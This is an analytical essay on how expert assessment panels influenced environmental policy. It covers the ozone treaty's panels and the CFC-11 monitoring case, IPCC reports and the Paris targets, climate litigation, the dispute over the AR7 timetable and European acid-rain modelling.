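The parties to the Montreal Protocol set up their assessment panels in time for a first round of reports in 1989. The science panel found that, under the cuts agreed in Montreal, chlorine in the stratosphere would keep rising and the Antarctic hole would never close. It also found that ending CFC use completely would not be enough unless governments also dealt with two chlorinated solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. At a meeting in London the next year, the parties agreed to end CFC use and added both solvents to the protocol.

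| Meeting | Latest international assessment | Limit on CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* | Half the 1986 level from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Panel reports of 1989 | None from 2000, apart from small exemptions |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Panel reports of 1991 | None from 1996, apart from small exemptions |

Grundmann argues that strong rules did not depend on scientific consensus. He is right about the first step, but the much deeper cuts came later, after panel reports explained why the earlier ones would fail. Under the 1987 limits alone, the ozone layer would have kept thinning.

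Three panels now cover the science of the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and technology and economics. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes the science panel's four-yearly assessments as "direct scientific input to the Montreal Protocol process". The panel's procedure is simpler than the IPCC's because governments do not approve its summary line by line. Under the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) timetable for the 2026 assessment, outside experts were to review the chapters in April, a meeting in Geneva was to cover the executive summary in July, and the authors were to deliver the summary in September. Scientists can keep control of the wording partly because governments can argue instead at the annual meeting where they decide how to respond.

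### The panel on technology

A science panel can calculate how fast chlorine will fall under a given schedule, but it cannot judge whether makers of refrigerators or circuit boards could meet it. Parson argues that the technology panel answered this second question and, once the treaty existed, did more than the other panels to make controls stricter.

Before 1987, the companies that made CFCs had much of the knowledge about alternatives and a strong incentive to describe those alternatives as distant and expensive. The technology panel filled its committees on refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons largely with engineers from companies that bought CFCs, along with people who sold alternatives. If one member claimed that nothing else could clean a circuit board, another could describe a factory that had stopped using CFCs.

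This happened with CFC-113, which electronics companies used to wash flux off their boards after soldering. In early 1988 AT&T announced that a solvent based on compounds from citrus peel worked for some of its boards. A greater obstacle was that US military contracts specified CFC cleaning, and many civilian manufacturers followed the military standard. Engineers from companies, the armed forces and the EPA tested the alternatives together, and the military began to accept boards that passed. Some companies found they could change the soldering so that the boards needed no washing. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, had stopped using CFC solvents by about the start of 1992.

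In 1989 the technology panel reported that industry could cut its use of the five CFCs by more than 95% by 2000, and in London the parties agreed to phase them out by that year. In Parson's account, each round of assessment and regulation made the next one easier. Stricter limits gave companies a reason to look for substitutes and to send good engineers to the committees, where they could learn what competitors had tried. The committees could then report that more was possible, and the parties tightened the limits again. Companies often moved faster than the panel had expected.

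The engineers had a personal stake in the work that people who write climate reports seldom have, because they brought back solutions to their employers' problems. The arrangement therefore depended on the limits. Without a date when CFC-113 would disappear from the market, an electronics company would have had little reason to have an engineer look for a replacement or to tell its rivals what it had found.

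Relying on industry also had a drawback, because chemical companies favoured substitutes they could make and sell, above all hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 1993 an East German manufacturer, with help from Greenpeace, began selling a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons, which much of the industry had dismissed as too flammable. Hydrocarbon models later took over much of the world market, but by then HFCs had spread through air conditioning and commercial cooling. Governments had to act again in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), commits countries to reduce HFC consumption by 80% by 2047.

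The panel had less success where users insisted that they had no alternative. Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests, and industrial countries agreed to stop using it by 2005. The United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 use, to protect growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. American use fell sharply over the following decade, so the limit worked, but more slowly than the limit on CFCs.

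### CFC-11 as a test of monitoring

Factories worldwide were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 by 2010, and countries had reported almost no production since about 2006. Old refrigerators and building foam still leaked it. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was making it again.

Montzka and colleagues inferred the rise in CFC-11 emissions from air samples taken at remote stations. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere, so with no emissions its concentration would fall by roughly 2% a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by a little under 1% a year, so leaks were replacing somewhat more than half of what broke down. After 2012 the decline slowed by half, although the stock of old equipment should have been leaking less. A change in high-altitude winds could have caused some of that slowdown, but the difference in concentration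 between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which suggested a new source in the north. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and cautioned that changes in the stratosphere might account for as much as half of this increase.

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and other atmospheric scientists then independently located much of the source, using stations in South Korea and Japan downwind of eastern China. In 2019 they reported that emissions from eastern China, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the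 global increase.

China inspected foam factories and closed illegal producers. Two papers in 2021 reported that annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, to roughly 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the average before the increase, and that annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes. The science panel thought the episode was unlikely to have a statistically significant effect on the ozone layer's recovery, according to *Cooling Paradox Must Be Addressed*, an account of the parties' talks in 2021.

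This was a partial success for monitoring. The treaty's own reporting system did not detect any of the new production, because it depends on governments to declare what their companies make. Independent measurements detected it only about six years after it began. Scientists could trace part of it because two stations happened to be downwind, but they never identified the source of the rest. The science panel told the parties in 2021 that the global network still had significant gaps. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has since warned that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

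Similar discrepancies keep turning up. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, do not match the emissions that countries report. The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, or ingredients for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exemption rested on an assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. The science panel's 2022 report had already found that feedstock emissions were larger than expected. The parties now have an assessment that contradicts the assumption behind the exemption, and whether they change the rule will be a good test of Article 6.

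### The world without the treaty, and the date of recovery

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a simulation of a world in which governments never restricted ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By the 2060s, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

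These figures compare the controls with 80 years of unrestrained growth. That alternative seems too pessimistic, since people would probably have acted as sunburn and crop damage became obvious. But CFCs persist for so long that the ozone layer would still have been depleted for much of a century after that.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen roughly a third of the way to where they were before the ozone hole appeared.

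More recent estimates put the Antarctic recovery somewhat later. American government scientists expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris could delay global recovery by up to a decade. The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is out. The full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

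Year-to-year changes in the ozone hole are a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. At its worst point in 2025, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman estimated that it would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 level. Someone who looked only at the hole's size might have concluded that ozone protection was succeeding in 2025 and failing in 2026. Periodic assessments prevent this mistake by separating the long-term trend from the effects of weather.

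### How much credit assessment deserves

Trade restrictions and money explain most of the participation by developing countries. Parties had to stop importing CFCs, and later some products that contained them, from countries outside the treaty. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, at first stayed out but joined in 1992. China and India refused to join until the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund to pay for their conversion, and no scientific finding would have persuaded India to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. An executive committee runs the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes.

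The panels also estimate how much money the fund needs, but governments do not have to provide it. The technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The parties had provided $965 million for the previous three years. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that they agreed on $695 million in November 2026. If that figure is right, it is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate.

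The phase-out was fast largely because substitutes were cheap, but the cheap substitutes were partly a result of assessment. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes when estimates of ozone loss fell and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. The technology panel then spread knowledge of alternatives among companies that might otherwise have taken years to find them. Replacing CFCs looked much more expensive in 1986 than in 1992, and explanations that credit only the low cost leave out the reasons for that change.

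Governments have never restricted nitrous oxide under the treaty, although the science panel has repeatedly reported on it to them under the same Article 6. In 2009 NOAA scientists calculated that nitrous oxide emissions, weighted by ozone-depletion potential, had become the largest remaining human threat to the ozone layer. Most of the gas comes from fertilised soil, and farmers have no substitute for nitrogen. The comparison with chemicals that had substitutes is imperfect, because climate agreements also cover nitrous oxide and governments may prefer to deal with it there. It still suggests that a trusted panel with a direct route into law achieves little when the remedy is expensive and the cost falls on many people.

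Assessment probably deserves most credit for the tightening of the rules between 1988 and 1992, when panels showed that the existing cuts would fail and that deeper ones were feasible. It deserves a substantial share for getting governments to negotiate in 1986, less for the 50% cut they agreed on, and very little for the fact that every country joined the treaty.

The permanent panels can claim only part of this. Governments created them through a treaty that already contained binding limits, so for as long as they have existed, a report could lead to a stricter law within a year or two. Before 1987, academies and temporary groups of scientists did the assessing, and their reports had no such route into law. Their work led to bans on CFC spray cans in the United States and a few other countries, and eventually helped to start serious negotiations. Those negotiations began in 1986, twelve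 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, when the world was making about as much CFC as it had in 1974.

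## What assessment changed in climate policy

The UN climate convention has no procedure like the Montreal Protocol's for turning expert reports into tighter limits, and its parties decide nearly everything by consensus. Even so, IPCC reports came out before the 1992 convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), they have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades.

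The fact that a report came before an agreement is weak evidence that it influenced the agreement. The IPCC publishes every few years and the UN climate conference meets almost every year, so some report will precede any agreement. Reports have also preceded failures. The IPCC finished the main volumes of its third assessment in March 2001, the same month President Bush rejected Kyoto. Its fourth, in 2007, came two years before the Copenhagen conference failed to produce a binding treaty. Records of what negotiators did with a report are better evidence, as are figures from a report that were written into law.

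### The 1992 convention and the Kyoto Protocol

Governments were already considering a climate treaty when the UN General Assembly endorsed the new IPCC in December 1988, and the Assembly asked the panel for advice on what a convention might contain. In 1990 the panel reported that people would have to cut emissions immediately by more than 60% to keep carbon dioxide (CO₂) and other long-lived gases at their existing concentrations. Formal talks opened early in 1991, and governments signed the convention in June 1992.

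The convention's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. This matches the 1990 report, which treated accumulated gas as more important than one year's emissions. The commitments bear no relation to the 60% figure, since industrial countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The report probably influenced the treaty's stated objective but had little effect on its commitments.

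In Berlin in April 1995, governments agreed to negotiate numerical limits for industrial countries, which led to the Kyoto Protocol. The IPCC did not complete the report that found a "discernible" human influence on climate until eight months later, but that report does seem to have affected the American position. In Geneva in July 1996, Timothy Wirth, a senior State Department official, defended the report against its critics and announced that the United States would support binding targets, which it had resisted until then. Bill Clinton was president before and after the announcement, so a change of party cannot explain it. But Wirth also wanted flexible rules that would make the cuts cheaper, and the Senate's vote a year later showed that he had committed the country to little.

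Negotiators set the Kyoto targets by bargaining. The European Union had proposed a 15% cut and the United States a return to 1990 levels, and industrial countries settled on an average of about 5% below 1990. Scientists had more influence on the units used to count emissions. Kyoto covers six types of greenhouse gas, and to add them together governments adopted the IPCC's global warming potentials, which compare the warming from a tonne of each gas with that from a tonne of CO₂. The IPCC's 1995 report gave methane a value of 21, so capturing 1,000 tonnes of methane at a landfill counted as much toward the national total as avoiding 21,000 tonnes of CO₂ at a power plant.

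Comparing methane with carbon dioxide requires choosing a time period, and scientific evidence alone could not settle that choice. Methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down within decades, so the IPCC's earlier values for its global warming potential were 56 over 20 years, 21 over 100 years and 6.5 over 500 years. Governments chose 100 years and still use that period under the Paris Agreement, with an updated IPCC value of 28.

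### How 1.5°C entered the Paris Agreement

The IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, has the best documented influence on a treaty. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute over the panel's next reports notes that people have credited the assessment with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

Assessment's clearest contribution was to explain why emissions have to stop. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report found that warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO₂ people have emitted. For a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, the total since 1870 had to remain under about 2,900 billion tonnes, and people had already emitted about 1,900 billion by 2011. If warming depends on the total, it continues until net emissions reach zero, and cutting them by a fixed percentage only slows it. The Paris Agreement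 therefore includes an aim that the Kyoto Protocol lacked, to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century.

The temperature limits have a more mixed origin. European ministers endorsed 2°C in 1996 and the UN conferences of 2009 and 2010 took it up, though the IPCC never recommended it. From 2013 to 2015 delegates questioned more than 70 experts, many of them IPCC authors, in meetings called the structured expert dialogue. The two facilitators concluded that governments should not treat 2°C as a safe "guardrail" and that less warming would be preferable, but said the science on 1.5°C was less robust. By then small island states had spent years campaigning for 1.5°C, and more than 100 countries supported them.

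Governments put the 1.5°C limit into the Paris Agreement before anyone had assessed it thoroughly, and asked the IPCC to deliver a report on it in 2018. Experts had helped to discredit 2°C as a safe level, but much of the pressure to replace it came from the countries with the most to lose at 2°C.

### The 2018 report and net-zero targets

The IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming found that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at that level and by more than 99% at 2°C. To limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut CO₂ emissions to about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

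The strongest evidence that the report changed policy comes from the United Kingdom. In April 2018 the energy minister, Claire Perry, said that the government would ask its official climate advisers to review the country's long-term target once the report was published. Ministers sent the request a week after publication. The advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and in June 2019 Parliament adopted that target in place of its earlier one, an 80% cut. As with the American task force on spray cans in 1975, officials had said beforehand that they would wait for a particular assessment. But other things had also changed. School strikes and street protests took place in the months before the vote, and clean technology had become cheaper, so the advisers put the cost of net zero at 1–2% of national output in 2050, about what Parliament had accepted for the 80% target in 2008.

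New Zealand's 2019 law required a cut of 24–47% in methane from farming and waste by 2050, a range taken directly from the scenarios in the IPCC's 1.5°C report. In 2025 a different government decided to weaken the target to 14–24%. Net-zero targets predated the report, as Sweden had legislated in 2017 for net zero by 2045. The report seems to have given many governments a common date when some were already looking for one.

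Some researchers have tried to measure influence by counting citations. In 2016 Lutz Bornmann and colleagues searched policy documents for 191,276 papers on climate change and found mentions of only 1.2% of them. The share could be low because officials who rely on the IPCC have no need to cite the papers behind it, or because officials ignore research altogether. Citations of the IPCC itself can overstate its influence, because a ministry can cite a report in support of a policy it would have adopted anyway.

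### Emissions and projected warming

In 1990 people emitted a little under 23 billion tonnes of CO₂ from fossil fuels. The Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers, projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, about two-thirds more (ZDFheute, *"Global Carbon Project": Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen*, 2026). That is 0.4% less than in 2025, but mainly because oil use fell by 1.9%, probably as a result of the war in Iran. Total CO₂ emissions still rose from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes because emissions from cleared and burning land increased.

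Growth has slowed, however. HeadTopics' *Emisiones globales de CO2 suben en 2026 pese al descenso del petróleo* (2026) reports that total emissions are 51% above their 1990 level but grew by an average of only 0.3% a year from 2016 to 2025, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. Corinne Le Quéré of the University of East Anglia pointed out in Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025) that, in the previous year's budget, 35 countries had reduced emissions while their economies grew, twice as many as a decade earlier.

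The UN Environment Programme estimates future warming each year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the latest figures, and the same newspaper's *Off target* (2025) gives the figures for the two previous years.

| Edition | Warming by 2100 under current policies | If countries carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
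| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

If countries also met their net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C. According to the 2026 analysis, it is too late to keep to 1.5°C with no more than a small overshoot. On its most favourable path, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century. That path requires cutting global greenhouse gas emissions by 18% between 2025 and 2030, but the latest pledges would cut them by 5–8%.

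Small changes in these figures are easy to misread. Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement between 2024 and 2025. The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) credited the improvement to solar panels and electric vehicles in China and Europe, but these could explain at most the remaining 0.2°C or so. The outlook under the pledges worsened in 2026 because the United States had formally left the Paris Agreement and analysts had revised past emissions upwards, as co-author Anne Olhoff explained in The Straits Times' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action, UN chief warns*. The American departure also appeared to narrow the gap between what countries pledge and what their policies will achieve, but only because analysts no longer counted the American pledge.

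The improvement is larger over a longer period. In 2015 the UN Environment Programme expected warming of 3–3.5°C if countries carried out their first Paris pledges. Many researchers used a scenario that led to more than 4°C as their baseline for a world without climate policy, and 2.8°C looks like a great success by comparison. But the economist Richard Tol objects in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) that such high-emission scenarios depend on a return to coal that is now hard to imagine. One critique he cites found that they might require mining in Antarctica. Some of the apparent progress since then therefore comes from correcting an unrealistic baseline.

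Cheaper technology is a real improvement, but it cannot be cleanly separated from policy. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attributed about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012 to government policies that enlarged the market, such as Germany's guaranteed prices for solar power. Germans had several reasons for that policy, including opposition to nuclear energy after the Chernobyl accident, so the IPCC deserves at most part of the credit for the policy.

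### No world without the IPCC

In 2022 governments approved an IPCC summary with an estimate that, without climate laws, the world would have emitted 5.9 billion tonnes more greenhouse gas in 2016, roughly a tenth of the total. If the estimate is right and a tenth of the effect was due to the IPCC, the panel prevented about 0.6 billion tonnes that year. If half was due to the IPCC, it prevented about 3 billion. Both figures are consistent with the substantial rise in emissions since 1990, so the rise does not show whether the panel had a large effect, a small one or none.

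To know what the IPCC changed in climate policy, researchers would have to compare the real world with one that lacked the IPCC, and decide what that world had instead. Without the IPCC, national academies and ministries would probably have published their own assessments, as they did for ozone until 1985, and each delegation could have chosen whichever suited it. Tol, a severe critic of the IPCC, thinks its main achievement was to prevent this. He argues that without a common body of knowledge, negotiators would soon go from arguing about policy to arguing about the facts.

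Governments took from IPCC reports the unit they use to trade one greenhouse gas against another, the reasoning behind net zero, and the net-zero date that several parliaments wrote into law. The evidence that assessment influenced goals and measurement is therefore good. The evidence that it influenced the size of emission cuts is much weaker, because governments bargained over those cuts in Kyoto and each chooses its own under the Paris Agreement. No study can reliably estimate how many tonnes of emissions were avoided through the influence on goals.

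### Findings with legal force

Some of the panel's numbers have become legally binding on governments that never agreed to them in a treaty. In 2013 the Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. The government was heading for a cut of about 20% by 2020. Urgenda relied on the IPCC's 2007 report, which said that industrial countries as a group would have to cut emissions by 25–40% from 1990 levels by 2020 in scenarios that gave a reasonable chance of keeping warming near 2°C. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the state's human rights obligations required it to cut emissions by at least 25% by 2020.

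The range appeared in a box in one chapter, and governments had never approved it line by line. It came from scenarios that made assumptions about how to divide the effort between rich and poor countries, and it was not a recommendation. It became a legal minimum because governments, including the Dutch one, had cited it at later UN conferences, and because the Netherlands had itself planned on a 30% cut until 2011. The court also rejected the state's argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, a common excuse for adding to a diffuse harm, and held that every country must do its part. The government closed a coal plant early and restricted others, and emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

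Courts cannot always use a global figure to set one company's target. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, a figure drawn from the 2018 report. An appeals court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage that applied to a single oil company.

The International Court of Justice gave the IPCC's reports wider recognition in an advisory opinion of July 2025. Its judges had met IPCC authors before the hearings, and they noted that the participating countries agreed that the reports were the best available science. The court found that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate and may have to make reparation if they breach it. It also held that a state can be held responsible even if many others contributed to the damage, since scientists can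 calculate each state's share of emissions. The opinion is not binding, but national judges can rely on it.

In the United States, a statute gave the assessments' findings legal force, which the government has now withdrawn. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate pollutants from vehicles if, in its judgement, they endanger public health or welfare. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the act. In its 2009 endangerment finding, the EPA concluded that these gases endanger the public, relying heavily on assessments by the IPCC and American scientific bodies. Industry groups and several states complained that the agency had handed its judgement over to the IPCC. A federal appeals court rejected this complaint in 2012, saying that the EPA did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it considered a scientific question.

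The finding obliged the EPA to set emission standards for cars and supported later rules for power plants. In 2025 the agency proposed repealing it on legal grounds and also disputed the science, citing a report by five researchers whom the Department of Energy had chosen. The National Academies responded that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute. In February 2026 the agency rescinded the finding and the vehicle standards on the grounds that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. States and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court. The episode suggests that a well-supported assessment is difficult to overturn, but that a government can avoid acting on it by reinterpreting the law that gave it effect.

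### Who can judge past policy

An owner of a risk needs to know whether earlier measures worked. Tol argues that the IPCC is badly placed to find out, because it would be judging the policies of the governments that approve its summaries. Officials will accept a warning that their plans are too weak, since plans are always changing, but they are far less willing to approve a finding that a policy they championed wasted money or did nothing.

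Economists, including Scott Barrett, had been predicting since the early 1990s that countries would not sustain a treaty with ambitious binding targets. According to Tol, a late draft of the IPCC's 2014 summary set out this research clearly, but government representatives removed it. He writes that at the end of that year, negotiators in Lima gave up on binding targets and turned to the national pledges that became the basis of the Paris Agreement. Delegates had been discussing this change openly for years, yet the panel could not say in its summary that the old approach was failing.

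A similar dispute had broken out in 1995, when economists valued lives by what people could pay to reduce a risk, which made richer people's lives appear worth more. India and other poorer countries objected, and delegates disavowed the chapter in the summary. Tol regards this as political interference with published research. But the delegates had a point, because how to compare deaths in rich and poor countries is an ethical question that economists have no special authority to answer.

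His most telling evidence concerns carbon taxes. He compared forecasts from 24 models in the IPCC's database with five studies of what carbon prices had achieved in practice. Three of the five found that each dollar of tax per tonne reduced emissions by about 0.12%, so a $50 tax would cut them by about 6%. Of the 24 models, 21 predicted larger reductions. If later studies confirm the result, the IPCC will have to report that governments' policies have done less than expected and that its earlier reports made the task look too easy.

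Five studies is a small sample, and two of them were more optimistic than the others. Tol also acknowledges a grievance, writing that the IPCC "has a long history of ignoring what I have to say". Governments approved the estimate of 5.9 billion tonnes, which shows that they will accept some judgements on past policy. But that estimate was favourable and named no country, whereas Tol is concerned with unfavourable findings about policies with an identifiable sponsor.

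He would keep the panel but transfer control of it from foreign and environment ministries to research ministries, funding agencies or national academies, which have less to defend. These bodies might attract more independent authors, but approval by a science academy would probably commit a government to less than approval by its own diplomats. This problem would be worse for a panel on the loss of human influence, because governments that automate welfare offices and police work would be approving an account of their own conduct.

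### The dispute over the seventh report

The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023 and still has no publication dates for the three main volumes. In earlier cycles governments settled the dates within two years. This time they are divided over the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The review informs the next round of national targets, and the second one ends in November 2028.

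The IPCC's sixth assessment played a prominent part in the first global stocktake, according to *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk as countries clash* (Civillini, 2024). That review ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels. The agreed text also repeated the IPCC's finding that a 1.5°C path required cutting emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019 levels. Bill Hare, head of the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors had attended the workshops and pushed back when countries made unsupported claims.

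By October 2026, delegates had narrowed the choice to four timetables. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets them out.

| | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
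| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Most developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028. According to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that want a longer timeline. They say that researchers in poorer countries need more time to publish work that the IPCC can assess, and that small ministries cannot review several long drafts at once. Supporters of the 2028 date accuse some of these countries of stalling to avoid pressure for deeper emissions cuts.

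Each explanation is probably true of some countries. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees clear obstruction alongside legitimate concerns about inclusion. Kenya has little obvious interest in protecting oil sales. But Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Zambia suggested the IPCC could meet the 2028 date and still protect developing countries by keeping review periods from overlapping and giving those countries more support. A country worried only about capacity should find that proposal attractive.

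The dispute over the report's date is also indirect evidence of its influence, because oil exporters would have little reason to spend three years fighting over a report they expected everyone to ignore. They may overestimate its importance, however. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate convention, told Carbon Brief that reports in 2028 would increase the pressure for stronger language without changing countries' "fundamental calculations of interest".

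The United States, which had been the IPCC's biggest funder, sent no delegation to the panel's session in February 2025, its first absence in the panel's history, and quit the panel in January 2026. American scientists can still take part if universities or other observer organisations nominate them, but the panel has lost both money and a government that could be held to its findings. Talks in Addis Ababa broke down in October 2026, the sixth failure in a row to agree on dates. Governments also left without a budget, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting described a "serious funding crisis".

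The IPCC agreed on a 2027 budget at an online session that December but put off a decision on the timetable for its next reports until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that the reports would be ready for the global stocktake only if the timetable was decided by the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, called the panel's upbeat announcement "misleading" and said work would continue under very difficult conditions. If the later volumes slip into 2029, negotiators at the stocktake will have to rely on the IPCC's 2022 assessments of impacts and emission cuts, which were published two years before average warming first exceeded 1.5°C for a full year.

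## Tests from other panels: acid rain, radiation and cancer hazards

The ozone treaty had affordable substitutes and a procedure that turned panel reports into tighter limits. Climate policy has had neither for most of its history, so comparing the two cannot show whether cost or procedure mattered more. The cases of acid rain, nuclear fallout and the weedkiller glyphosate have other combinations of remedy cost and procedural strength, which makes the two effects easier to separate.

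### Acid rain in Europe

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns to acid in the air and can come down in rain a thousand kilometres away. In 1967 the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén argued in a newspaper that foreign smoke was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. He had data because Swedish researchers had been measuring what fell in rain since around 1950 (Hov and Grennfelt, 2025, *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy*). Britain and West Germany, two of the largest sources, were unconvinced.

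In 1979 more than 30 governments from both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. The convention set no emission limits, but the governments agreed to share a monitoring network, EMEP, whose stations all measured pollution in the same way. EMEP's modellers used the data to estimate how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country. A Norwegian minister could then say roughly how much of the acid in Norway's lakes came from Britain, using an estimate that British officials had helped produce.

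Under the 1985 sulphur protocol, each party had to cut its emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. The 30% figure was a round number that ten countries had already promised each other, and no scientist had calculated that lakes needed a cut of that size. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join. The 21 parties exceeded the target and together cut emissions by over half.

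The protocol itself may have had little to do with this. In 2005 the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared countries that ratified it with countries that did not. The ratifiers had cut more, but countries already inclined to cut were also more likely to join. After accounting for that, they found no detectable effect from the protocol.

West Germany's change of position in 1982 is more revealing. It had resisted controls while the damage seemed to be in Scandinavia, and began to push for them when German scientists reported that forests at home were dying. Barrett and Sunstein would expect this, since the country had discovered that it would gain from controls. But it learned this from its scientists, as Haas would expect. Most of the forests survived, so the scientists had overestimated the danger.

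The next protocol relied much more on assessment. In 1988 a group of researchers agreed to define the critical load as the most pollution an ecosystem can receive without significant harm, according to current knowledge. A lake on granite has a lower critical load than a lake on limestone because granite neutralises less acid. National teams used a common method to map critical loads across Europe.

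Modellers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, combined the maps with a computer model called RAINS. The model uses each country's expected energy use to calculate its sulphur emissions and the cost of reducing them. It then uses EMEP's results to work out where the sulphur will land, and compares the deposition in each area with the critical load. The modellers could also run the calculation in reverse, setting a deposition target and looking for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would meet it.

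For example, suppose a lake district can bear 0.5 grams of sulphur per square metre a year and receives 1.5 grams. If governments agree to close 60% of the gap, deposition has to fall by 0.6 grams. Two countries could make the cuts.

| | Nearby country | Distant country |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting 100,000 tonnes | $100 million | $40 million |
| Fall in deposition from that cut | 0.2 g | 0.05 g |
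| Cut needed to reach the target alone | 300,000 tonnes | 1,200,000 tonnes |
| Total cost | $300 million | $480 million |

The distant country can remove a tonne of sulphur for less than half what it costs the nearby country, but so little of its sulphur reaches the lakes that it is cheaper to protect them by cutting the nearby country's emissions. A rule that every country must cut by the same percentage doesn't account for this.

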